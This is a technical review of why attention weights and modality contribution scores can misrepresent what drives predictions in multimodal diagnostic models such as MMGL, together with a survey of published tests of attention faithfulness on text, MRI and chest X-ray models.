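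The coefficient $\beta_j$ is how much the output changes when $v_j$ rises by one unit and the attention weights stay fixed. Both $\beta_j$ and the score depend on the same column of *P*, but $\beta_j$ weights each entry by $w_i$, which may be large, small or negative, whereas the score weights all entries equally.

A model with two modalities, demographic data and connectivity, shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose that both rows of *P* are (0.2, 0.8) for every patient, which is possible if the query and key matrices respond only to features that all patients share. The mixed values are

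$$\hat{v}_{dem} = 1.2\,v_{dem} + 0.8\,v_{con}, \qquad \hat{v}_{con} = 0.2\,v_{dem} + 1.8\,v_{con}$$

If the next layer has learned the weights 9 and −4, the output is

$$y = 9\,\hat{v}_{dem} - 4\,\hat{v}_{con} = 10\,v_{dem}$$

Because the connectivity terms cancel, changing the connectivity value cannot affect the output, even though connectivity has a score of 0.8. The demographic data, with a score of 0.2, fully determine the output.

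A trained network is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation, but a partial one is enough to mislead. With weights of 9 and −3, the output is $10.2\,v_{dem} + 1.8\,v_{con}$. Connectivity still scores four times as high as demographic data, although its coefficient is less than a fifth as large.

The same mismatch is possible for any attention matrix that the softmax can produce. Because all the entries of *P* are positive and each row sums to one, the matrix *I* + *P* is always invertible. So for a fixed *P*, any set of modality coefficients can be produced by some choice of weights $w_i$, and the scores alone do not limit the contributions. The weights in a real model are more constrained because *P* varies between patients and the same weights apply to all of them. This constraint may make attention match influence more closely, but nothing makes the two proportional.

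When attention does vary between patients, its effect depends on which modality is attending. With the earlier weights of 9 and −4, if the demographic row shifts from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.9), the output becomes $9.1\,v_{dem} + 0.9\,v_{con}$. If the connectivity row makes the same shift instead, the output is $10.4\,v_{dem} - 0.4\,v_{con}$. Connectivity scores 0.85 in both cases, but a higher connectivity value raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second.

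### The size of the value vectors

Attention weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write the output of an attention step as a sum of terms $\alpha f(x)$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f(x)$ is the transformed value vector. A vector with a length near zero adds almost nothing to the sum, even if its weight is large, so they propose measuring the length of the whole product.

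They applied this measure to BERT, a language model that gives a great deal of attention to a marker that separates passages of text. The marker's transformed vectors tended to be shortest where its attention weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed much less than you would expect from the weights. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). The lengths still varied, typically by about 22% around their average, and in one attention head the longest vector was thirteen times as long as the shortest.

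MMGL's formula does not keep the four modalities' value vectors at similar lengths. If connectivity has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 1, while demographic data have a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 10, the demographic term is longer, at 1.0 against 0.6. Multiplying each attention weight by its vector's length only partly corrects the score, because a long vector may still have no effect on the next layer's output or be cancelled by another vector.

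### Attention that encodes the diagnosis

MMGL also passes the sixteen entries of the attention matrix directly to its later layers, so the diagnosis can depend on the pattern of attention as well as on the values that attention has mixed. Zheng and colleagues intend this, as they regard the matrix as a description of how the modalities differ in each patient.

Their training objective strengthens the effect. It adds up three terms:

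$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{GNN} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_g + \eta\mathcal{L}_{sp}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{GNN}$ is the error of the final prediction, and $\mathcal{L}_g$ combines penalties on the shape of the population graph. $\mathcal{L}_{sp}$ is the error of the auxiliary classifier, which predicts the diagnosis from the attention matrix alone. Zheng and colleagues set both λ and η to 1, so the auxiliary classifier's error has the same weight in the loss as the error of the final prediction. Training can reduce $\mathcal{L}_{sp}$ by making the attention matrices of autistic and control participants differ, whether or not the modality that gains attention provides any evidence.

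Suppose, as an invented example of how this could produce a misleading score, that autistic participants moved more in the scanner and that the query of the functional-quality modality picks up this movement. In participants who moved a lot, functional quality gives 0.85 of its attention to connectivity and 0.05 to each of the others. In participants who lay still, it gives 0.25 to each modality, as the other three modalities do in all participants. Connectivity then scores 0.40 in the participants who moved and 0.25 in those who did not. A chart would show high connectivity scores in the autistic group and even scores across modalities in controls, as Zheng and colleagues' charts do. The difference between the groups would have come from head movement, and the connectivity data could be the same in everyone.

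No published result shows that MMGL works this way, but the published charts cannot rule it out. Zheng and colleagues also plotted the attention matrices in two dimensions and found compact, well-separated clusters for the two classes. They took this as a sign that the matrices capture real differences between the classes. But the training objective rewards this separation, so the clusters provide little evidence about which modality's data the model needed. Training a version without the auxiliary classifier, and without passing the matrix to later layers, would show whether the contrast remains, but the paper's ablations do not include this test.

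Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, showed that networks can learn to use attention as a signal even without an auxiliary classifier. They trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The query had access to the whole review, but the model could attend only to the first five words and to four filler tokens, A, B, C and D, which were the same in every review. The filler therefore held no information, and an attention step that highlighted important words would have ignored it.

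| Reviews | Attention to A | Attention to B, C and D | All filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68.0% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Negative | 0.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |

The attention step had apparently used the whole review to classify it as positive or negative, then passed on the result through its choice of filler token. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut. They suggest that the same tokens were selected in repeated runs because the numerical representation of "A" happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the reverse is true of the other three. A reader who interpreted the weights as measures of importance would conclude that the letter A makes a review positive.

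Bai and colleagues also propose a remedy. They first train the later layers with random attention weights, which cannot encode information about the label, and then freeze those layers and train only the attention. MMGL's training instead rewards attention weights for encoding that information.

Explanation methods that don't use attention can have the same problem. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods in which one network selects the important parts of an input and a second network makes a prediction from them. When the two networks train together, the first can predict the answer itself and encode it in which parts it selects. One such method, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image.

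To show that the selector was encoding the answer in its choice of pixels, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on random selections of pixels, so it could not learn what the selector's choices meant. Given the single pixels the selector had chosen, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits. They repeated the test on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X reached 75.0% accuracy from the image patches it selected, but the evaluator reached only 54.0% from the same patches. A clinician looking at those patches would have found little to support the diagnosis.

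Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this observation into a definition. Let *v* be a set of inputs that an explanation can select, let $x_v = a$ mean that those inputs have the values *a*, and let $E_v = 1$ mean that the explanation selected them. The explanation encodes the label *y* if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

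$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

The explanation's selection of these inputs carries information about the label beyond what their values provide. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with an explanation that highlights a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is likely. Anyone who learned this rule could diagnose pneumonia from which feature was highlighted, even though neither height nor hair colour has any bearing on pneumonia.

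The definition covers explanations that select some inputs and hide the rest, so it does not apply directly to MMGL, which gives every modality a score. It is still relevant to reading the charts. If connectivity stands out in people the model classifies as autistic and the scores are even in everyone else, a doctor could guess the model's classification from the shape of the chart, and that alone would make the chart look informative.

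### Other patients in the graph

A patient's attention matrix is computed from that patient's data, but the diagnosis is not. MMGL passes information along the links of its population graph in two steps, so that a patient's result also depends on neighbours and on neighbours of neighbours. In a simplified version with one step, the combined representation of patient *u* is

$$z_u = \sum_v a_{uv} h_v$$

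where $h_v$ is the representation of patient *v* and $a_{uv}$ the strength of the link. If the patient's own representation has a weight of 0.3 and seven neighbours have 0.1 each, 70% of the weight belongs to other people. The contribution scores divide up the patient's own modalities and have no entry for anyone else.

Zheng and colleagues select neighbours at random from the linked patients, including when they test the model on a new patient. If the neighbours differ between two runs, the same patient can receive different probabilities but identical contribution scores from the same data.

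Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of graph. Without a population graph, the attention module reached 86.5% on ABIDE, about three points below the full model. With a graph that linked each person to their nearest neighbours, it reached 84.3%, well above the result with the graph from non-imaging data. A patient's modalities also affect the diagnosis by determining who their neighbours in the graph are. Age and sex could matter mainly through this effect, which would not show up in the attention they receive from other modalities.

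The graph affects the scores as well. Among its penalties is a smoothness term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{smh} = \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where *N* is the number of patients and $A_{ij}$ the strength of the link between patients *i* and *j*. It makes differences between linked patients costly. Each representation contains the patient's attention matrix, so the penalty pushes linked patients towards similar matrices and hence similar scores. Most links in MMGL's graph join people with the same diagnosis. Some of the uniformity within the autistic group may therefore come from this penalty and not from a shared feature of autism.

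### Penalties on the gates

In MM-GTUNets, the gated model of Cai and colleagues, training can change the scores without changing the diagnosis at all. Because the shared embedding is the average of the imaging and non-imaging embeddings, the gated sum can also be written as

$$Z_{final} = \left(\tau_{img} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{sh}\right)\odot Z_{img} + \left(\tau_{non} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{sh}\right)\odot Z_{non}$$

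So half of each shared gate acts on imaging data and half on non-imaging data. The score formula instead compares the squared imaging and non-imaging gates with the squared shared gates. The table shows two invented settings in which all gates of the same kind have the same value.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging gate | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Non-imaging gate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Shared gate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
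| Total multiplier on imaging | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total multiplier on non-imaging data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Imaging score** | **0.53** | **0.99** |

The two settings produce the same final embedding and the same diagnosis for every patient. But from the scores, a reader would conclude that the two sides matter about equally in setting A and that the model uses almost only imaging in setting B.

The training objective can favour one setting over the other:

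$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \omega_{img}\mathcal{L}^{img}_g + \omega_{non}\left(\mathcal{L}^{non}_g + \eta\mathcal{L}_r\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the prediction error. The other terms are penalties on the population graph, weighted by $\omega_{img}$ and $\omega_{non}$. If these weights are the contribution scores, as the shared symbols suggest, then penalties of 0.30 for imaging and 0.35 for non-imaging data give a weighted penalty of about 0.323 in setting A and 0.300 in setting B. Training would therefore push the model toward setting B, although its predictions there are no better than in setting A.

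Two features of the penalties have little to do with evidence about autism. First, the smoothness part of each penalty depends on squared distances between embeddings, so halving the size of one side's embeddings would cut that part to a quarter. Second, the additional term $\mathcal{L}_r$ is always positive and applies only to non-imaging data, so the objective favours a higher score for imaging if the two sides are otherwise equal. Cai and colleagues' finding that fMRI has the highest weight may still be right, and their results without imaging data are consistent with this, but the size of the weight is hard to interpret.

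### Sign, total and interaction

Even a score that tracks the size of each contribution well can mislead, because attention weights are never negative and so can hide a conflict in the evidence. If connectivity points towards autism and a questionnaire points away from it, a chart of the scores still shows two positive shares. In tests on language and image models, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, found that the input with the most attention counted against the model's answer in 28% to 40% of cases on three datasets.

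Because the shares have a fixed total, they also don't measure how strong the evidence was. Suppose that connectivity adds 3 to the log-odds of autism in one patient and each of three other modalities adds 1. In another patient, connectivity adds 0.3 and the others add 0.1 each. If the log-odds start from zero, the model gives the first patient a probability of 99.8% and the second 65%. Ideal shares would be the same for both patients, at 0.5 for connectivity and about 0.17 for each of the others. The fixed total also means that one modality's share can rise merely because another's has fallen.

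Shapley values avoid both limitations, because they can be negative and they add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that attention weights cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. It also proves that attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow through the network, gives Shapley values within a layer.

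That result is less reassuring than it sounds. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) derives a similar correspondence and calls it trivial. In its version, the value of a group of inputs is the sum of their individual flows, so each input's Shapley value is its own flow. The same paper suggests that the original construction may break the rule that Shapley values treat equivalent inputs equally. More important for a diagnosis, the Shapley values divide flow through the attention weights, and a fair division of that flow does not necessarily divide credit for the diagnosis fairly.

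Interactions are harder still to express as one number per modality. Puli and colleagues give an example with three coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. If *c* is 1, the label copies *a* with 90% probability, and if *c* is 0, it copies *b* with 90% probability. Someone who knows only *a* can predict the label with 70% accuracy, and also knowing *c* raises this to 90% when *c* is 1. Knowing *c* alone doesn't help predict the label. An explanation that highlights only the flip the label copied, *a* or *b*, omits *c*, which determined which one it copied.

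Jethani and colleagues give a clinical example. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, suggests that heart imaging will be informative about the risk of death, while a normal level suggests that a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin matters here because it determines which image to consult. In an attention model, a modality can do the same through its query, which directs attention to other modalities. MMGL's score credits only the modality that receives the attention, so the modality that directed it could score close to zero.

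Each off-diagonal entry $P_{ij}$ of the attention matrix is the amount of modality *j*'s value that the network adds to modality *i*'s. Two modalities interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. $P_{ij}$ does not measure this, and it can be large even in a model where the two modalities do not interact.

### When the score would equal a contribution

There is a simple model in which attention comes close to measuring contributions. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a network with one attention layer, in which a single classification token attends to all the inputs and a linear layer turns the result into a prediction. With one attention head, the output is

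$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

Each input contributes its attention weight times $w \cdot v_j$, the part of its value that the linear layer uses. If these parts all have the same sign and similar sizes, the attention weights are close to the inputs' shares of the output. Specifically, if the largest part is at most *k* times the smallest in size, each attention weight is within a factor of *k* of that input's share.

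The published version of MMGL would need four changes to take this form. It would have to drop the extra copy of each value, use the same weights for all four mixed vectors, stop passing the attention matrix to later layers and classify each patient without the graph. The score $C_j$ would then take the place of $\alpha_j$.

Even in the simple model, the attention weights exactly equal the shares only if $w \cdot v_j$ is the same number for every input. Since the weights sum to one, the output is then that number however the network distributes its attention, so the scores are perfectly accurate only when attention has no effect on the output.

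"Contribution" also needs a definition, because an input's measured effect depends on how one removes it. Setting its value to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed subtracts exactly its term from the output. Removing the input before the softmax instead increases the remaining weights so that they sum to one, and the output does not change if all the inputs have the same value.

Developers of such a simple model would have little reason to report attention weights alone, because they could report the products $\alpha_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$. These have a sign, reflect the size of the values and add up to the output. Lopardo and colleagues similarly find that methods based on gradients, or on changes to the input, capture more useful information than attention weights do.

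## Tests of attention weights as explanations

In the simple network that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, attention weights can come close to each input's share of the output, but this has to be tested in trained models. Researchers began such tests in 2019 on language models that attend to words, and others later ran similar tests on medical images.

### Alternative attention patterns

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, expected that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on networks that classified texts, answered questions about a passage or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Two of the tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to recognise a diabetes code and the other to distinguish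 acute from chronic anaemia.

Most of the networks processed the text with a BiLSTM, an encoder that goes through the words in both directions and gives each word a vector that also reflects its context. An attention step combined these vectors into one, and a final layer turned the result into a prediction. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained networks with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

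They measured the importance of words in two ways. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how much the output changes. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each word with the attention weights held fixed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A range in the table means that the averages differed between the two classes.

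| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simple encoder: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts on baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes code | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

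A τ of 0.42 means that two rankings agree on about 71% of pairs, compared with half for unrelated rankings. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 in τ on average, so their imperfections as measures are less likely to explain attention's low agreement with them.

For the second property, Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights at random, which often barely changed the output. They then searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that differed as much as possible from the original weights α while the prediction stayed almost the same:

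$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the output probabilities, and ε is a small tolerance. In one film review, the network attended mainly to "waste" and gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. Alternative weights that emphasised "was" left the probability at 1%. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be the main reason for the prediction, and that showing either set of weights would therefore mislead.

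The contrast between the encoders suggests that part of the cause is the BiLSTM, which spreads information across neighbouring words before the attention step. The vector for "was" may therefore already contain much of what "waste" contributes. Liu and colleagues cite later work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who also attributed the problem to similarity among the encoder's vectors.

### Erasing attention weights

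Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding criterion. They tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention step by importance, and disregarded how those vectors relate to the original words. They set one weight $\alpha_i$ to zero, rescaled each remaining weight to $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_i)$ so the weights again summed to one, and reran the rest of the network.

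Serrano and Smith used networks that sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of films, businesses and products. The main design applied attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document. They tested the second step, which usually covered ten sentences or fewer.

Erasing the sentence with the most attention nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random sentence did, so the weights were informative in that limited sense. However, the difference between the two effects was often close to zero, even when one sentence had 0.4 more attention than the other. In roughly 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any of which would be enough to support the prediction.

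To test the whole ranking, they erased sentences or words, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should change the class after few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. The gradient reflects how later layers use a vector, which the attention weight does not.

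The attention order did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient order. Serrano and Smith tested 16 models whose encoders mix information between words. In ten of them, the gradient order gave a smaller decision-changing set than the attention order in more than half of the documents. This counts against attention even if the gradient order is not the best one, because the smaller set shows that attention ranked less important items too high. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

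### What the reply changed

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that whether attention weights count as explanations depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a test should involve the whole model. Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace, in searching for alternative weights, had detached the attention weights from the parts of the network that compute them. The search could then change each weight freely for each text, producing weights that the trained network might never produce for any input.

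They therefore trained complete new networks to match the original predictions with attention patterns as different as possible. These networks found alternative patterns, but ones closer to the originals than those of Jain and Wallace, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that an attempt to extend the method from classification to question answering and sentence inference failed to produce different patterns.

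Wiegreffe and Pinter also excluded datasets on which the networks did not need attention, arguing that attention cannot explain a result that does not require it. By this standard, MMGL is a borderline case because it lost little accuracy without its attention module.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter moved the attention weights into a simpler classifier, which has no access to context and averages its word representations using those fixed weights. It performed better with the original weights than with the alternative ones, so the original weights contain information that is useful beyond the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation.

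This result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem, because attention weights can pass the transfer test by encoding the answer, without showing which words led to it. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, which filler token the network attended to revealed whether a review was positive or negative. A simple classifier given those weights could learn this pattern and predict most labels correctly.

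The reply weakened one argument, because a search that changes weights by hand cannot establish that a network's attention is arbitrary. The objection does not apply to the low agreement between attention and leave-one-out, which was measured without altering any weights. The erasure experiments are more open to it, because Serrano and Smith also changed weights by hand. They rescaled the weights to keep the combined vector from shrinking to sizes that did not occur in training, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

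### Testing the direction of an effect

The experiments of 2019 dealt with how much an input matters, not with whether it counts for or against the model's answer. Liu and colleagues check the direction with their faithfulness violation test, which takes the input $x^*$ with the largest weight in absolute size, replaces it and records the change in the model's confidence:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

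Here $f(x)_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. The explanation fails the test for that input if

$$w(x^*)\cdot \Delta C < 0$$

where $w(x^*)$ is the weight that the explanation gives to $x^*$. In an invented example, a model gives a patient an 80% probability of autism and connectivity has the highest contribution score. If replacing the connectivity data raises the probability to 88%, ΔC is −0.08. The chart presented connectivity as support for the diagnosis, although it had counted against it.

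Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets of text and images. They also combined attention weights with gradients, which indicate how the output would change if an attention weight rose. The table shows the share of cases in which each combination failed.

| Weight for each input | Business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
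| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Restoring the sign helped, but using only the size of the gradient helped as much or more, even though the resulting weights are still never negative. This is probably because attention alone often highlights an input with almost no effect, and a tiny effect can be positive or negative. A failure therefore does not always mean that the highlighted input counted strongly against the answer.

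Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, which multiplies attention by the length of the transformed vector, did about as badly as attention alone. On two models that answer questions about images, both methods failed in about 40% of cases but did well on common tests of faithfulness. Those tests remove many inputs at once, which can hide a mistake about the most prominent one.

Liu and colleagues also added nonlinear layers to their text models and found that failures generally became more frequent for almost every method. This matters for MMGL because several steps separate its attention matrix from the diagnosis. The test is limited because it checks only the top-ranked input, and because a network may produce odd outputs when part of its input is missing. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of replacing inputs to reduce the second problem.

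### Medical codes and brain MRI

Attention explanations entered clinical research partly through medical coding, the assignment of diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, studied a network that assigns 8,922 codes and highlights passages by attention. They trained simple linear models to imitate the network's predictions and used those models to explain them. The linear models' predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's. A classifier used in place of a clinician's ratings labelled 65 of 99 explanations from the linear models informative, against 48 of 99 from attention. Similar predictions do not prove that the linear models rely on the same words as the network, but the attention explanations had no advantage in plausibility to offset doubts about their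 faithfulness.

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, by Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), is a more direct precedent for modality scores. Their network used four types of MRI image (T1, T1 with a contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR) to distinguish lower-grade from high-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, with about 88% accuracy. They tested 16 methods that produce a heatmap for an already trained network. They left out attention because it is part of the model, so differences between explanations would have been hard to separate from differences between models.

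The researchers measured how much the network relied on each image type by calculating Shapley values from its accuracy with different combinations of types, setting the omitted images to zero. They then added up the positive heatmap values for each type and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. Three heatmap methods gave the same heatmap for every type, so they produced no ranking to compare. For the other 13, the average τ ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. Four image types form only six pairs, so these figures correspond to about 3.8 and 5.6 pairs in the right order, compared with an average of three for a random ranking.

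Jin and colleagues concluded that most methods identified the important image types correctly, but with large variation between patients. Their reference ranking may account for some of this variation, because it reflects the network's accuracy over the whole test set, whereas each heatmap describes one patient. The network may well rely on different image types in different patients.

The results were worse when the heatmaps had to highlight the right features as well as the right image type. Jin and colleagues generated artificial tumours whose shape indicated the grade. The shape was always correct in the contrast-enhanced T1 image and correct 70% of the time in the FLAIR image. After training the network, they tested it on cases in which the two images contradicted each other. It was correct 99% of the time when only the contrast-enhanced image was right, and never when only the FLAIR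 image was right.

The FLAIR images in the training data contained real information about the grade, but the trained network did not use them. A faithful explanation of this network should therefore put all its weight on the tumour in the contrast-enhanced image. All 16 methods averaged below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Six neurosurgical trainees and fellows also rated heatmaps from the real patients. One wanted the contrast-enhanced image to come first because it took up 90% of their reading time. The raters agreed with one another only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.16). A computed measure of plausibility, based on tumour outlines, did not clearly separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Jin and colleagues observed that the doctors tended to assume that the heatmap was faithful and to accept or reject the model's suggestion according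 to whether the heatmap looked plausible. They therefore recommend testing faithfulness before plausibility.

### Chest X-rays and vision-language models

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests attention in medical vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and generate an answer. The questions included whether a chest X-ray showed an enlarged heart. The attention heatmap averaged the weights between the last piece of text and the image patches over heads and several layers.

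The audit's first test measured whether the most attended patches fell inside boxes radiologists had drawn around the finding, in 637 cases. As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan moved the boxes or placed boxes at random. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, attention covered on average 3.7% of the true boxes, 4.2% of boxes shifted to the side, and 5.2% of random boxes further away. Without these controls, a reader could have taken a few heatmaps that happened to overlap the heart as confirmation.

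A second test used more exact outlines of ten findings in 643 images. No heatmap method for the vision-language models placed more than 22% of its total weight inside the outlines. Two conventional classifiers trained on chest X-rays served as a check that the test could detect a good heatmap, and their heatmaps did significantly better than shuffled ones on every measure. But one classifier's heatmaps placed only 20.9% of their weight inside the outlines, less than the best vision-language result of 21.4%, so this measure alone does not separate the two groups.

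Neither test establishes faithfulness, because a model may rely on a part of the image that radiologists did not mark. To address this in the third test, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each patch in turn with grey, recorded how much the model's margin for its answer fell, and calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the attention weights.

| Model | Correlation between attention and occlusion effect | Share of occlusion effect inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
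|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

The correlations are weak, and for four of the five models they have the wrong sign. Attention underestimated how much the MedGemma models relied on the marked area and overestimated how much Qwen3-VL did, so the same correction would not work for both.

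LLaVA-RAD's attention correlates positively with occlusion effects, but those effects are close to zero. The model gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. It still produces a heatmap because attention weights always sum to one.

On a second set of 300 X-ray questions, the correlations for the MedGemma models were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Attention barely tracked the effects on either dataset, and the negative correlations on the main dataset did not recur on the second. Other explanation methods did no better on the main dataset. Integrated Gradients, which uses no attention weights, had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 with the absolute size of the effects in the three main MedGemma versions.

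Sadanandan and Behzadan say that every vision-language model they evaluated failed at least one test and that both classifiers passed all three, but their detailed comparison supports only part of the claim about the classifiers. In that comparison, one classifier passed the test against radiologists' outlines and an insertion test, which reveals an image piece by piece in order of supposed importance. Its heatmap scored 0.690 on the insertion test, compared with 0.666 for a random order, a small but reliable difference. The classifiers' heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, so their success does not show that attention weights can pass the tests.

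### How often researchers test faithfulness

Tests of this kind are uncommon even in research on explainable models. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies published from January 2020 to January 2024 on attention-based models that combine several kinds of data or process one kind in several ways. Attention was the most common basis for explanations. The review counted 81 uses of evaluation methods in 52 studies.

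| Type of evaluation | Uses |
|---|---|
| Qualitative judgement, such as inspecting examples | 47 |
| Objective measure classed as faithfulness | 18 |
| Other objective measure | 8 |
| Ratings or tests with human participants | 3 |
| Unclassified | 5 |

The figure of 18 overstates how many studies tested faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because Kibria and colleagues include scores such as BLEU, which measures how much a generated text overlaps with a human-written reference. A model can reproduce a human explanation word for word even if it reached its answer in another way. Two studies described in the review came much closer to a real test by progressively masking the most and least important parts of each modality and measuring how accuracy changed.

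In their review of healthcare studies, Kibria and colleagues found that researchers commonly judged explanations by comparing them with specialists' knowledge, as Zheng and colleagues did with their autism scores. None of the objective measures in the review quantified interactions between modalities. The review selected studies that discussed explainability, so evaluation is probably even rarer among studies that focus on accuracy and include an attention chart.

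### Training a model to match its explanation

Another response to these failures is to change the model. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train image classifiers to concentrate on regions that people have outlined in advance. "Attention" in their paper means a Grad-CAM heatmap, not softmax weights. If *H* is the heatmap and *M* is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, the average heatmap values inside and outside are

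$$h_{in} = \frac{\sum H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum M_{ij}}, \qquad h_{out} = \frac{\sum H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum (1-M_{ij})}$$

The training objective adds the difference between them to the ordinary classification error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\,(h_{out} - h_{in})$$

A network lowers this loss by moving its heatmap into the outline, and λ sets how much that counts relative to classifying correctly. Hundal and colleagues trained six types of network on breast ultrasound scans and photographs of pets and flowers. Their comparison method took its target regions from CLIP, a general model that links images and text, rather than from outlines.

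On the ultrasound scans, the overlap between heatmap and lesion was 34% to 43% with CAMAL and under 3% with the comparison method. Training rewarded this overlap, so it is weak evidence of faithfulness. To test faithfulness, Hundal and colleagues removed pixels in the order the heatmap ranked them and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. The area under the confidence curve, which is smaller when confidence falls faster, was 39% lower with CAMAL. When they restored pixels to a blank image in the same order, the area was 35.3% higher. Both area figures pool all the networks and datasets, so the gain on ultrasound alone could be larger or smaller.

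Accuracy did not fall overall. On ultrasound, one network reached 82.3%, compared with 70.3% under ordinary training, and another reached 89.6%, compared with 89.0%. The results suggest that a model can become easier to explain without losing accuracy, at least where someone can outline the relevant region.

For modality scores, the equivalent of an outline would be a statement of how much each modality ought to matter for each patient. Kibria and colleagues describe a model, the Concept Transformer, whose training pushes the attention weights *A* towards a pattern *H* that experts expect, with the penalty

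$$\mathcal{L}_{expln} = \lVert A - H\rVert_F^2$$

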